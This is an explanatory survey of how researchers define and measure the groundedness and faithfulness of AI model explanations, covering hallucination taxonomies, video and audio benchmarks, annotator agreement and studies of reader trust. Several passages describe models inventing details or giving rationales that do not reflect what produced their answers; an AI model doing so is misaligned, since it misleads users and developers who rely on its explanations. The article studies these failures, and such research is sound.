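# Groundedness and faithfulness of explanations written by AI models

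## What groundedness and faithfulness mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often give reasons along with their answers. A model may describe the contents of a document, photograph, video or recording, then use that description to argue for a conclusion. This text is called an explanation, or rationale, whether it comes before or after the answer. An explanation written step by step before the final answer is called a chain of thought. Users rely on explanations when they don't have time to watch the whole video, and developers read them to find out why a system made a mistake.

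A claim in a model's explanation is grounded if the supplied input supports it, and the explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the model's answer. An explanation that lacks either property can mislead readers. Researchers often confuse the two terms, and "hallucination", the most common term for ungrounded text, has several conflicting definitions.

### One clip, six claims

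Imagine a video clip twenty seconds long. A woman sits reading at a kitchen table. Yellow curtains hang at the window and a kettle stands on the stove. Twelve seconds in, the kettle whistles. The woman puts down her book and walks towards the stove, and the clip ends before she gets there. Someone asks a model why the woman got up. It answers that the water had boiled, and adds this explanation:

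> The kettle begins to whistle while the woman is standing at the sink. A dog barks in the next room. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level, and the woman walks over to take the kettle off the heat. The curtains are yellow.

To check such a text, researchers split it into atomic claims, the smallest statements that a checker can test on their own.

| Atomic claim | How it stands to the clip |
|---|---|
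| The kettle begins to whistle | Supported: the whistle starts at 0:12 |
| The woman is standing at the sink | Contradicted: she is sitting at the table |
| Water boils at 100 °C at sea level | Absent from the clip, true in the world |
| A dog barks in the next room | Invented: the soundtrack has no dog |
| She walks over to take the kettle off the heat | An inference: the clip ends too early to show it |
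| The curtains are yellow | Supported, but irrelevant to the answer |

An input entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the input is. A claim is unsupported if the input does not entail it, as with the claims about the sink, the boiling point and the dog. The picture also contradicts the claim about the sink. The dog is fabricated content, a specific detail that the model presents as observed but that is not in the clip.

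Checking claims against the clip tests the link from the input to the explanation. It leaves open whether the explanation has anything to do with the answer. The yellow curtains really are in the clip, yet the model would presumably have given the same answer had they been blue. To test the link from the explanation to the answer, an experimenter has to find out what the answer depended on, for instance by muting the clip and asking again. A deliberate change of this sort is an intervention. Either link can hold while the other breaks, which gives four combinations:

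- Grounded and faithful: the explanation cites the whistle, the clip contains it, and the whistle produced the answer. With the sound off, the model answers differently.
- Grounded but unfaithful: the explanation cites the whistle, but the model went by the sight of a kettle in a kitchen and gives the same answer for a silent clip.
- Ungrounded but faithful: the explanation cites a ringing telephone that the clip does not contain, and the model answers that the woman got up to take the call. The answer is wrong, and the explanation correctly reports what it rested on.
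- Neither: the explanation cites the barking dog, while the answer came from the sight of the kettle.

Research on images has found failures at both links. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) give examples of correct answers that follow from descriptions of things the image does not show, and of accurate descriptions followed by wrong answers. They use "visual faithfulness" to mean groundedness, or whether the image supports each descriptive step. They also warn that a model may get its answer directly from its internal representation of the image, through a learned correlation, and use the chain of thought only to justify it. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), which tests how models reason about small differences between images, names two failures that fit the two links, "perceptual blindness" and "perception-reasoning dissociation". *On the Faithfulness of Visual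 Thinking* (2025) requires the steps of a chain to causally influence the answer, not just look relevant to it.

### Plausibility and truth

Finding an explanation convincing does not test whether it is grounded or faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call how convincing an explanation is its plausibility, and argue that researchers do harm by confusing this with faithfulness. They describe a system whose developers train a separate component to write explanations by imitating human ones. These explanations will sound right, but nothing guarantees that they reflect how the system made its decision. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, is persuaded by the explanation, and assumes it gives the model's actual reasons.

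Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Checking against correct answers supplied by people does not help either, since an explanation of a wrong prediction can be faithful. Explanations can also improve users' performance without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with that system, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model decided.

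The argument applies only to faithfulness. Human checkers are well placed to measure groundedness, because anyone with the clip can hear whether the kettle whistles.

Faithfulness can still be tested indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg trace the tests in use in 2020 to three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third, which underlies tests that delete the supposedly important words from a text, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the validity of all three open. They point out that researchers have mostly used such tests to refute faithfulness with a counterexample, and that a counterexample can always be found because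 an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They would prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

Groundedness and faithfulness are both different from truth about the world. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) consider a model that is given a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues expect a researcher who works on summaries to call this a hallucination and one who works on general factual questions to disagree. In their view, anyone who uses the word implicitly assumes three things: a reference world that determines what is true, the part of that world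 the model can see, and a policy for handling conflicts between sources.

A claim's groundedness is judged only against the supplied input, even when that input conflicts with other sources, so a grounded claim can be false. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, so the answer 1998 is ungrounded even though it is factually correct.

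### Support from a text

Most later studies use a distinction that comes from work on automatic summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) define a hallucination as any part of a summary that the source document does not support. They exclude paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document, and they use "faithful" to mean grounded. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, and an extrinsic one adds material that the document does not contain. For example, given a BBC article about a London mayoral race, one system described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor. This error is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office. Another system gave the candidate Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel, which is an extrinsic error.

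Later papers define intrinsic and extrinsic errors differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses "intrinsic" only for content that contradicts the source, such as a statement that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine when the article reports its approval. It uses "extrinsic" for content that the source cannot verify. Khan's imaginary term as mayor would become extrinsic under this definition, because the article neither confirms nor contradicts it. *The Map of Misbelief* uses "extrinsic" in another sense, for claims without a basis in the model's training data. Counts of intrinsic and extrinsic errors from different papers are comparable only if the definitions match, and often they do not.

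An extrinsic addition may be true. One system correctly dated the London election to 2016, although the article does not mention the year. Maynez and colleagues are willing to accept such additions because human authors also use background knowledge in summaries. But their annotators found that more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. The systems they tested are far weaker than current ones, so the proportion has probably changed.

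In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define support, which they call Attributable to Identified Sources. A sentence *s* is attributable to a set of source passages *P* if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the statement "According to *P*, *s*".

The test works only on sentences that make sense on their own. "He was 25 years old" does not, because a reader can't tell who "he" is or when he was 25. A checker first has to use the context to expand the sentence, for instance to "George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out." The date of a statement also matters, because whether "Harrison died more than fifteen years ago" is true depends on when it was written.

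The expanded sentence passes when checked against an encyclopedia paragraph that puts Harrison's birth in February 1943 and the album in November 1968. The paragraph doesn't give his age, so the hearer has to subtract. Rashkin and colleagues also discuss a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, checked against a source that lists the three films at 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The running times add up to 558, but the hearer must also know that these films make up the trilogy. In practice, then, entailment includes some arithmetic and common knowledge, and the phrase "with a chosen level of confidence" leaves how much open to dispute.

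Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the source's accuracy out of the test and assign it to separate measures of source quality. The statement that water boils at 100 °C is true but fails the test, because nobody would say "according to the clip, water boils at 100 °C."

Definitions also differ on claims that the source neither confirms nor refutes. Liu and colleagues label claims as true, false or unknown, and count only false ones as hallucinations, so a summary full of unverifiable detail could still pass. The attribution test fails every unverifiable claim, which makes it better for measuring how much of an explanation comes from the input.

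### Support from video and sound

The simplest way to extend the idea to other media is to apply the same definition to a different kind of input. *OmniHallu* (2026) does this for images, video and audio, counting an output as hallucinated if it contains any claim that the input contradicts or fails to support.

This definition is too coarse for a clip with sound. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, muted videos of slips, crashes and breaking objects and asked six models about the sound. Five of the six invented matching audio on more than 80% of the muted clips. So a model that mentions the thud of a skateboarder on concrete may be inferring it from the picture. The MuRGAt benchmark, from *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses a stricter definition that requires support from a stated time segment and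 a stated modality, picture or sound. Under that definition, the whistle in the kitchen must be supported by the soundtrack from 0:12 onwards, not by the steam rising from the spout.

Models that describe video can make errors about time that don't arise with still images. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models, separates dynamic distortion from content fabrication. In dynamic distortion, the model identifies the right people and events but gets their order, duration, number or identity wrong. In content fabrication, the model describes something for which there is no visual evidence. The survey's borderline case is a model's statement that a person is standing up. This is distortion if the video shows the person sitting down, because the model has reversed a visible movement, and fabrication if the person never changes posture.

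The scheme's opening definition covers only claims that contradict the video, so it can miss an invented event outside the frame, which may not contradict anything shown. Its checklist also counts only the picture as evidence, so it doesn't clearly cover claims based on the soundtrack.

The evidence in a recording includes the words and tone of voice in speech, the order and number of other sounds, and the instruments and rhythm of music. *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an audio hallucination as a claim that the acoustic evidence does not support. This includes reporting sounds that never occur, making statements that conflict with the structure of the recording, and tending to answer yes when the evidence is lacking. One of its tasks is to report what a woman says in a recording that has no female speaker.

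Some papers try to distinguish hallucination from ordinary failures of ability, such as losing track of a complicated task. Readers can rarely tell from the output alone which occurred. A model that reports four beeps when the recording has three may have miscounted or guessed, but the difference doesn't matter for groundedness.

In *MISHAP-Bench*, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) object to scoring answers as right or wrong, since a right answer can contain invented details and admitting ignorance can be the best response available. They count a response as a hallucination if it presents something as fact without support from the relevant evidence. A model asked how often a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell gives a grounded response if it says that there is no cat, or that it can't tell from the recording. They check claims about the recording against the recording itself, and claims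 about its wider subject against facts that anyone can look up. Gemini 3.7 Flash hallucinated in 36.5% of its responses, but the researchers wrote the questions to provoke invention, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the model hallucinates in everyday use.

*Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (Mousavi, Jain and colleagues, 2025) also requires a model's reasoning to draw on the whole recording and attend to what the question is about, because a model can fail to do either without inventing any sounds.

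### Inferences and sources

The claim that the woman walks over to take the kettle off the heat does not fit any of these definitions well. No frame shows her doing this, but most viewers would agree with the claim. Uppaal and colleagues deal with such claims by dividing a chain of thought into perception steps, which describe what is in the image, and reasoning steps, which draw inferences from facts already stated. They score only the perception steps against the image. Wan and colleagues likewise discard reasoning sentences before scoring.

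Observations and inferences need different checks. A checker can compare an observation with a specific part of the input. For an inference, the checker has to ask whether the premises are grounded and whether the conclusion follows from them. Someone who scores an inference as an observation will either mark down sound reasoning, because no frame can show an intention, or accept the inference because it seems sensible, which tests plausibility rather than groundedness.

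If inferences are not scored, a chain that describes the image correctly and then reasons badly gets full marks. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) reports that chains free of hallucination almost always yield answers free of hallucination, which would make this a small problem. But Uppaal and colleagues found wrong answers at the end of accurate descriptions, so an answer can be mistaken without containing anything invented.

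Judging whether a model inferred a statement from its input or added it from memory is often difficult. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gives the clearest scheme for sorting such cases. Perez gave models a short brief of computed facts about a city neighbourhood, such as its population and shops, and asked them questions about the place. Each claim in the answers received two labels, one for its source and one for its correctness. The source label records whether the claim could have come from the brief alone. Perez illustrates the grid of labels with a made-up passage about central Paris.

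| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| From the brief | Brief-true: the area has 8,440 residents | Brief-false: it has over 90 restaurants (the brief lists 79) |
| From outside the brief | Recall: the area is part of the Marais | Hallucination: it has three metro stations (the brief has no transit data) |

The passage also states a density of roughly 27,000 people per square kilometre and mentions several bakeries. Both claims are true according to the brief, since "several" fairly summarises the count of bakeries. Claims from outside the brief that nobody can verify count as hallucinations.

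An accuracy score would count the restaurants and the metro stations as the same kind of error, although the model misread a number in one case and made something up in the other. It would also count the residents and the Marais as the same kind of success, so it would not distinguish a model that used the brief from one that ignored it and happened to be right. In the kitchen example, the boiling point of water is recall, the sink is a misreading and the dog is a hallucination.

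The boundaries between the cells are blurry. A human annotator and a judge model (a language model that decides whether evidence supports a claim) labelled the same 2,203 claims and agreed on 85%. Of the 330 disagreements, 88 concerned general remarks, such as that convenience stores offer limited fresh produce. The human treated these as fair inferences from the brief, while the judge model attributed them to outside knowledge. Another 51 concerned verdicts that followed from a false claim. The human marked these verdicts as false, while the judge model assessed them without considering that claim.

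Perez also planted a false premise in each conversation, and accepting it could count as a different type of error depending on the case. In the Chicago case, the user mentioned nonexistent supermarkets, and models that accepted them had to add facts, which counts as hallucination. In the Hanoi case, the user suggested that hardly anyone lives in a quarter where the brief gives about 40,500 inhabitants per square kilometre. Models agreed by calling the resident count low, which counts as misreading.

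Even when a figure matches the brief, the model might have produced it from memory. The grid measures whether the supplied text is enough to justify a claim. Only an intervention, such as changing the figure in the brief, can show whether the model used that text.

### How invented claims arise

When models invent details, they tend to invent ones that the scene makes likely. *When Thinking Drifts* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with chain-of-thought answers on ten video benchmarks. For three openly available models, chain of thought often lowered accuracy. It did the most harm on quick perceptual questions, such as whether the scene changes, but helped with counting actions. Many of the faulty chains the researchers read were logically flawless but relied on details that were not in the video, a pattern they named "visual thinking drift".

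In one of their examples, the question is whether a hairdryer did not work because it was unplugged from the start or because the person unplugged it during the video. The video gives no sign that anyone plugs it in. The model writes that the person is plugging it in, notes that it never seems to run, and concludes that the person might have unplugged it during the video. The model invented the claim that the person is plugging it in, but every step after that is reasonable.

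Their account starts from the way a model writes. It produces text in small units called tokens, and the probability of each next token depends on two terms:

p(next token) ∝ exp(language prior + visual likelihood)

The language prior measures how well a token continues the text so far, and the visual likelihood measures how well it fits the video. When the visual evidence is weak, the language prior determines the next token, and the model writes what people usually write about such scenes. As the text grows, the model relies more on its own words, so an invented detail affects everything that follows. The model doesn't go back to revise what it has written, and nothing in the process makes it check the video again.

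The account holds only if the language term outweighs the visual one. Studies of attention, the weighting by which a model draws on earlier material as it writes, give this some support. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of tokens and then declines, while attention to the model's own text keeps rising. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) describes a stronger shift away from the image in longer reasoning chains, and *Seeing Through the Chain* finds that models with reasoning training attend less to the image than the models they derive from.

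*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* interprets the same decline more mildly, as a sign that the image becomes redundant once the model has written down what it needs. This interpretation holds only if what the model wrote down is correct. On *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark of artificial worlds in which every fact is fixed in advance, the strongest models make almost no errors about what they observe directly, but they still go wrong when they must remember earlier observations or work out the consequences of an event.

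A small error rate adds up over a long explanation. Let *e* be the probability that any one step contains an error, and let *T* be the number of steps. One step is correct with probability 1 − *e*. If errors at different steps are independent and *e* is the same throughout, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that the whole chain is free of error is

(1 − *e*) × (1 − *e*) × … × (1 − *e*) = (1 − *e*)^*T*

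For *e* = 0.02 and *T* = 20, the formula gives 0.98^20, or about 0.67. A model that gets 98 steps in 100 right would therefore make at least one error in about a third of its twenty-step explanations. At fifty steps, the chance of an explanation with no errors falls to 0.36. Luo and colleagues, who apply the formula to video, simplify it to 1 − *Te*, which makes the chance of failure proportional to length. This approximation is accurate only when *Te* is small. For twenty steps it gives 0.60 instead of 0.67.

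The formula applies only to the chain. It also gives the chance of a correct answer if we assume that the answer is correct if and only if every step is correct, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) explicitly does. This assumption fails when an ungrounded chain ends in a correct answer.

The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, because in drift one invention causes the next. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured how often models lose track of a changing state as they reason. They erred on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and on 8.9% of steps that followed an error. The chance that a chain has no errors depends only on how often a model errs when all its earlier steps are correct, so (1 − *e*)^*T* still holds if *e* stands for that rate and the rate stays constant. Dependence mainly affects chains that already contain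 an error, where further errors are more likely.

The formula (1 − *e*)^*T* assumes a constant error rate, which is a simplification. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accuracy on repetitive tasks stays almost perfect up to a certain length and then collapses faster than the formula predicts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows that a record of past mistakes makes new ones more likely, and that larger models are no less prone to this, although the Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues instead that models routinely correct themselves midway and that the errors that matter fall on a small share of key tokens, so long outputs are more reliable than the formula implies. For an explanation of a video, the formula is best used as a rough baseline, and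 *e* has to be estimated by checking claims against the clip.

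## Human annotators and readers

Researchers hire people, called annotators, to compare explanations with their inputs. They use the labels to measure how often a model makes things up and to test automatic methods. Ordinary readers judge explanations too, often without access to the input.

### Units, instructions and disputes

An annotator can label a whole text, a sentence or an atomic claim. Giving the whole text one label takes the least work, but it doesn't show where the errors are. Two annotators might both reject the explanation of the kettle clip, one because of the dog and the other because of the sink, and they would count as agreeing. Labeling each claim avoids this, but someone first has to split the text into claims, and the annotator has to search the input again for each one.

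The instructions have to settle cases that the definitions leave open, such as how much inference to allow. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), two annotators checked each sentence of a summary. They first studied standard examples and passed a quiz on difficult ones. Along with each label, they recorded intermediate decisions, such as whether the sentence was ambiguous and whether the document supported it. A second annotator then reviewed the work. Five judge models then labelled the same sentences, and the annotators rechecked any sentence where a model disagreed with them. This step catches mistakes but makes the labels less independent of the models, which is a drawback if researchers later use the labels to evaluate similar models.

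*What's Wrong?* (2024), a study of meeting summaries, used at least three annotators per summary. The annotators answered yes-or-no questions about types of error and gave reasons. The researchers mixed in reference summaries that a careful annotator should judge correctly, and an expert was available to discuss hard cases.

The rule for resolving disagreements between annotators can change whether a summary is labelled consistent with its source. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) lists the rules used for several collections of labelled summaries. In FRANK, a summary counts as consistent if most annotators found no factual error. In SummEval, it counts only if every annotator gave it the top mark. If one of three annotators finds an error, the summary therefore passes under FRANK's rule but fails under SummEval's.

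### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement can be misleading when most claims are supported, because two careless annotators who nearly always write "supported" will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose Ann and Ben label the same 100 claims:

| | Ben: supported | Ben: unsupported |
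|---|---|---|
| Ann: supported | 85 | 5 |
| Ann: unsupported | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 claims, so *p*ₒ = 0.90. Each calls 90% of the claims supported. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would say "supported" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of claims and "unsupported" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. So *p*ₑ = 0.82, and κ = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

Kappa is low here because Ann and Ben mostly disagree about which claims are unsupported. Between them they marked 15, but they agreed on only five of those. If each had called half the claims unsupported and they had still agreed on 90 claims, *p*ₑ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8. Kappas from datasets with very different error rates are therefore hard to compare.

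Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic that also works with more than two annotators or with missing labels. The annotators in *What's Wrong?* reached an average alpha of 0.764, between the study's thresholds for moderate agreement (0.667) and strong agreement (0.8).

High agreement doesn't make labels correct, since annotators can overlook the same error. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) compared annotators' labels for summaries of stories with labels that three experts had agreed on. The experts found 19 unfaithful summaries that the annotators had missed, but missed 11 that the annotators had caught. A single round of labelling, even by experts, probably undercounts errors.

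### When annotators average

A summary is usually defined as faithful to its source, meaning grounded in it, only if the source supports every sentence. Zhang and colleagues suspected that annotators who give one label to a whole summary will instead pass a text that is mostly right, which they call averaging bias. They call annotations "not locally faithful" when the label for the whole summary does not follow from whether its parts are supported. Suppose a summary has two supported sentences, scored 1, and one unsupported sentence, scored 0. The strict rule takes the minimum, 0, so the summary fails. But the mean is 0.67, and an annotator who goes by overall impression may pass it.

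Most benchmarks have no human labels for single sentences, so the researchers had five openly available judge models label them. They then tested whether the human label for each summary correlated better with the minimum or with the mean of its sentence scores. If annotators are strict and the judge model makes no mistakes, the minimum matches the human label exactly and the correlation is 1. For summaries of *M* sentences, each supported with probability *p*, the mean's correlation ρ with strict human labels is given by

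ρ² = *M* *p*^(*M*−1) / (1 + *p* + … + *p*^(*M*−1))

With three sentences and *p* = 0.9, ρ is about 0.95. So the mean should always do slightly worse, and if it does better, the annotators are not being strict.

The argument assumes that the judge models are accurate, because a single false alarm lowers the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean of three sentence scores only to 0.67. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the test can tolerate errors on up to 17.5% of sentences on the AggreFact-CNN benchmark, up to 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, and any rate below half on DiverSumm and HaluEval. The correlations below are for the largest judge model, Qwen3-32B.

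| Benchmark | Summaries | Correlation, minimum | Correlation, mean | Judges for which the mean did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

The two benchmarks with the clearest results are poor evidence about annotators. HaluEval's labels do not come from annotators, because its 10,000 reference summaries were assumed to be faithful and ChatGPT was asked to write its 10,000 false ones. Many of the datasets in AggreFact-Other originally had labels for claims or passages, so an overall impression could not have biased those labels. AggreFact-Other's texts also split badly into sentences, and the reviewers set aside 54% of the pieces they sampled as fragments or unclear.

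The two rules can give different results only for a summary that mixes supported and unsupported sentences. The reviewers found such a mix in 4% of the AggreFact-Other summaries they checked, while the judge models found one in 47%, so the judge models' errors may explain much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues write that the confidence intervals for the judge models' error rates lie below the limits, but the intervals in their appendix extend above those limits on both AggreFact benchmarks.

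The manual checks are more convincing. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries labelled "faithful" although all five judge models had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful on AggreFact-CNN, 7% on DiverSumm, 14% on HaluEval and 40% on AggreFact-Other. The researchers reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. One summary put Barcelona six points clear, when the article said that the manager was six games from the title. Other confirmed errors were scraps of web text such as "CLICK HERE", which an annotator might reasonably ignore. The reviewers were also not fully blind, because they knew the judges had flagged these sentences.

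The researchers repeated the comparison on TofuEval and MSumBench, two datasets in which people had labelled individual sentences. They split each sentence into about five claims. The mean did better for every judge on both datasets, by 0.03 to 0.16. In a manual check of 20 sentences that people had passed but all five judges had flagged, nine contained a real error. One of the nine described a resolution as passing "with unanimous support", although the source recorded only that the ayes had it.

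Annotators clearly pass some texts that contain local errors, but how often they do so is uncertain. Requiring all five judges to agree probably misses many cases, and the correlations are an insensitive measure. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the mean's lead in correlation was only 0.03 even when averaging produced 60% of the labels.

Even a modest bias in human labels affects the metrics that researchers validate on them. On TofuEval, Qwen3-32B's claim judgements correlate with the human labels at 0.34 under the strict rule and 0.47 when averaged. Both figures use the same judgements, so a developer could improve a metric's validation score by making it more lenient. Models trained on such labels may learn the same leniency. It is safer to have people label each claim and to compute the label for the whole text from those labels. The same concern applies to human labels for other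 media, including those used for MuRGAt.

### Readers who cannot see the image

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) examines readers who cannot check an explanation against the image it describes, such as a blind person who asks an app about a photograph. It proposes two scores that could warn these readers about bad explanations.

Visual fidelity measures whether the image supports the explanation. A language model, GPT-4o by default, turns the visual details in the explanation into yes-or-no questions, worded so that "yes" confirms the detail. A model that can see the image then answers them:

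visual fidelity = questions answered "yes" / all questions

Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation favours the chosen answer over the alternatives. The method masks every answer option in the explanation, so that the text can't win by repeating its conclusion. It then rewrites each option as a statement and uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that the masked explanation entails it:

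contrastiveness = *P*(chosen answer) / sum of *P* over all options

In the paper's example, a model must classify a photograph as morning, noon, afternoon or dawn. It wrongly answers noon, citing a clock on a building and shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak. The image does not support the detail about the shadows, and visual fidelity is 0.50. The masked text entails noon with probability 0.98 but also afternoon, the correct answer, with probability 0.72. Morning and dawn add almost nothing to the total, so contrastiveness is about 0.98 / 1.72 = 0.57. The explanation mentions the clock but not the time it shows.

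Visual fidelity measures groundedness, and contrastiveness measures how well the text supports the model's answer. Neither measures faithfulness. In most of the experiments, the model wrote the explanation after giving its answer, so the explanation could not have produced the answer.

Two experts labelled 100 examples for each quality. For visual fidelity, their kappa with each other was 0.68, and their kappas with the automatic score were 0.51 and 0.49. For contrastiveness, the kappas were lower, at 0.46 with each other and 0.44 and 0.39 with the score. In a separate check of 210 generated questions, reviewers judged about 95% of the questions and 95% of the answers correct.

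Part of the gap for visual fidelity may come from a difference in rules. The experts were instructed to fail an explanation if any visual detail was wrong, while the automatic score passed it if at least half the details were correct. Under these rules, an explanation with three correct details and an invented one would fail with the experts but pass with the automatic score. Zhang and colleagues describe the same conflict between using the minimum and using the mean.

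The scores also help to tell right answers from wrong ones. On A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, the product of the two scores averaged 0.30 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A measure of common-sense plausibility differed by only 0.03. The scores did much worse on VizWiz, which consists of questions from blind and low-vision people about their own photographs. There, the average product was higher for GPT-4o's answers marked wrong than for those marked right. Flaws in the answer key partly explain this. Of 20 answers that were marked wrong but had high visual fidelity, 12 were valid.

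For the user study, He and colleagues chose 100 questions from A-OKVQA, half of which the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B had answered correctly. Participants saw the question, answer and explanation, but not the image, and judged whether the answer was right. Each condition had 30 participants and 300 judgements. The accuracy figures exclude "unsure" responses.

| Shown to participants | Wrong answers believed | Right answers rejected | Accuracy |
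|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 60.7% | 14.0% | 59.1% |
| With a random score | 50.7% | 18.0% | 59.9% |
| With visual fidelity | 58.7% | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| With contrastiveness | 56.7% | 8.7% | 64.1% |
| With the product of both | 45.3% | 8.7% | 70.2% |

People who saw only the explanation believed six in ten wrong answers. Showing them the product of the scores reduced this share by 15.4 percentage points, but showing them a random number reduced it by 10, so much of the drop may occur because any score makes people more cautious. The random number also made people reject more right answers, and their accuracy hardly changed. The product raised accuracy by about 11 points, and this gain is therefore better evidence that the scores help than the drop in wrong answers believed.

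A follow-up study separated the effect of the explanation from that of the answer. When participants saw only the answer, 63% to 86% of their responses were "unsure" across the A-OKVQA groups. After they read the explanation, this fell to 17% to 38%, but accuracy among the other responses rose in some groups and fell in others.

### Whether fluent errors raise trust

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI system. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Adding links to sources instead helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowering agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%, even though 189 participants never opened a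 link. People also agreed with fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%).

Results for chains of thought, also called reasoning traces, are less clear. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed participants answers to science and mathematics exam problems that most of them could not solve. Each condition had 25 participants. They accepted 54.2% of wrong answers when given no explanation, 58.0% when given an argument for the answer, and 46.9% when given arguments for and against it.

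Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures don't support this. With a trace, acceptance of right answers rose from 60.4% to 75.0%, while acceptance of wrong answers stayed at 54.0%. "False trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation (47.3%). Each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of four points means little.

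An explanation of a wrong answer need not contain anything invented, so these two studies don't isolate the effect of fabrication. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) isolated it in *Critical or Compliant?* by planting errors in otherwise sound explanations. Each of 800 participants saw an image, a short scenario, a model's moral verdict and its explanation. When the explanation contained a fabricated detail, 66.3% reported an error, compared with 15.5% for clean explanations. Average trust fell from 3.23 to 2.22 on a seven-point scale, so fluency alone did not preserve trust in this study.

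But these participants could see the image, and they judged whether the reasoning contained an error before they rated their trust. People who missed a planted error of any type reported an average trust of 3.12, almost the same as for clean explanations, while those who noticed one reported 1.99. Existing distrust may explain some of that difference, since people who already distrust a system may look harder for errors. Participants reported errors in 47.0% of explanations with neutral wording and 40.5% of those with confident wording, but their trust ratings were the same for both.

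Readers seem to trust a model less for inventing details if they can check the input and have a reason to do so. Readers without the input can judge only the text, and an invented detail can be as fluent and consistent as a true one.

### What people cannot see

Human labels can settle whether most claims are grounded but, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, not whether an explanation is faithful.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentences in a chain of thought a later one depends on. They took reasoning texts that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. Eighty people then tried to pick which of four candidate sentences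 the later one depended on, with the regenerated sentence as a hint.

In one problem, a man runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although the sentence that restates the problem, including the sprint length, is an obvious choice. The model could presumably still read the sprint length in the question itself.

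Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Neither a technical education nor experience with AI made a difference. Pooling their judgements helped only a little. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right 40% of the time.

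## Automatic checking of claims against text and data

Checking every claim by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have automated the work. Most automatic checkers for text split the explanation into atomic claims, rewrite each claim so it can be understood on its own, find the relevant part of the source, test whether that part entails the claim, and combine the verdicts into a score. These researchers usually call the score "faithfulness", although it measures groundedness.

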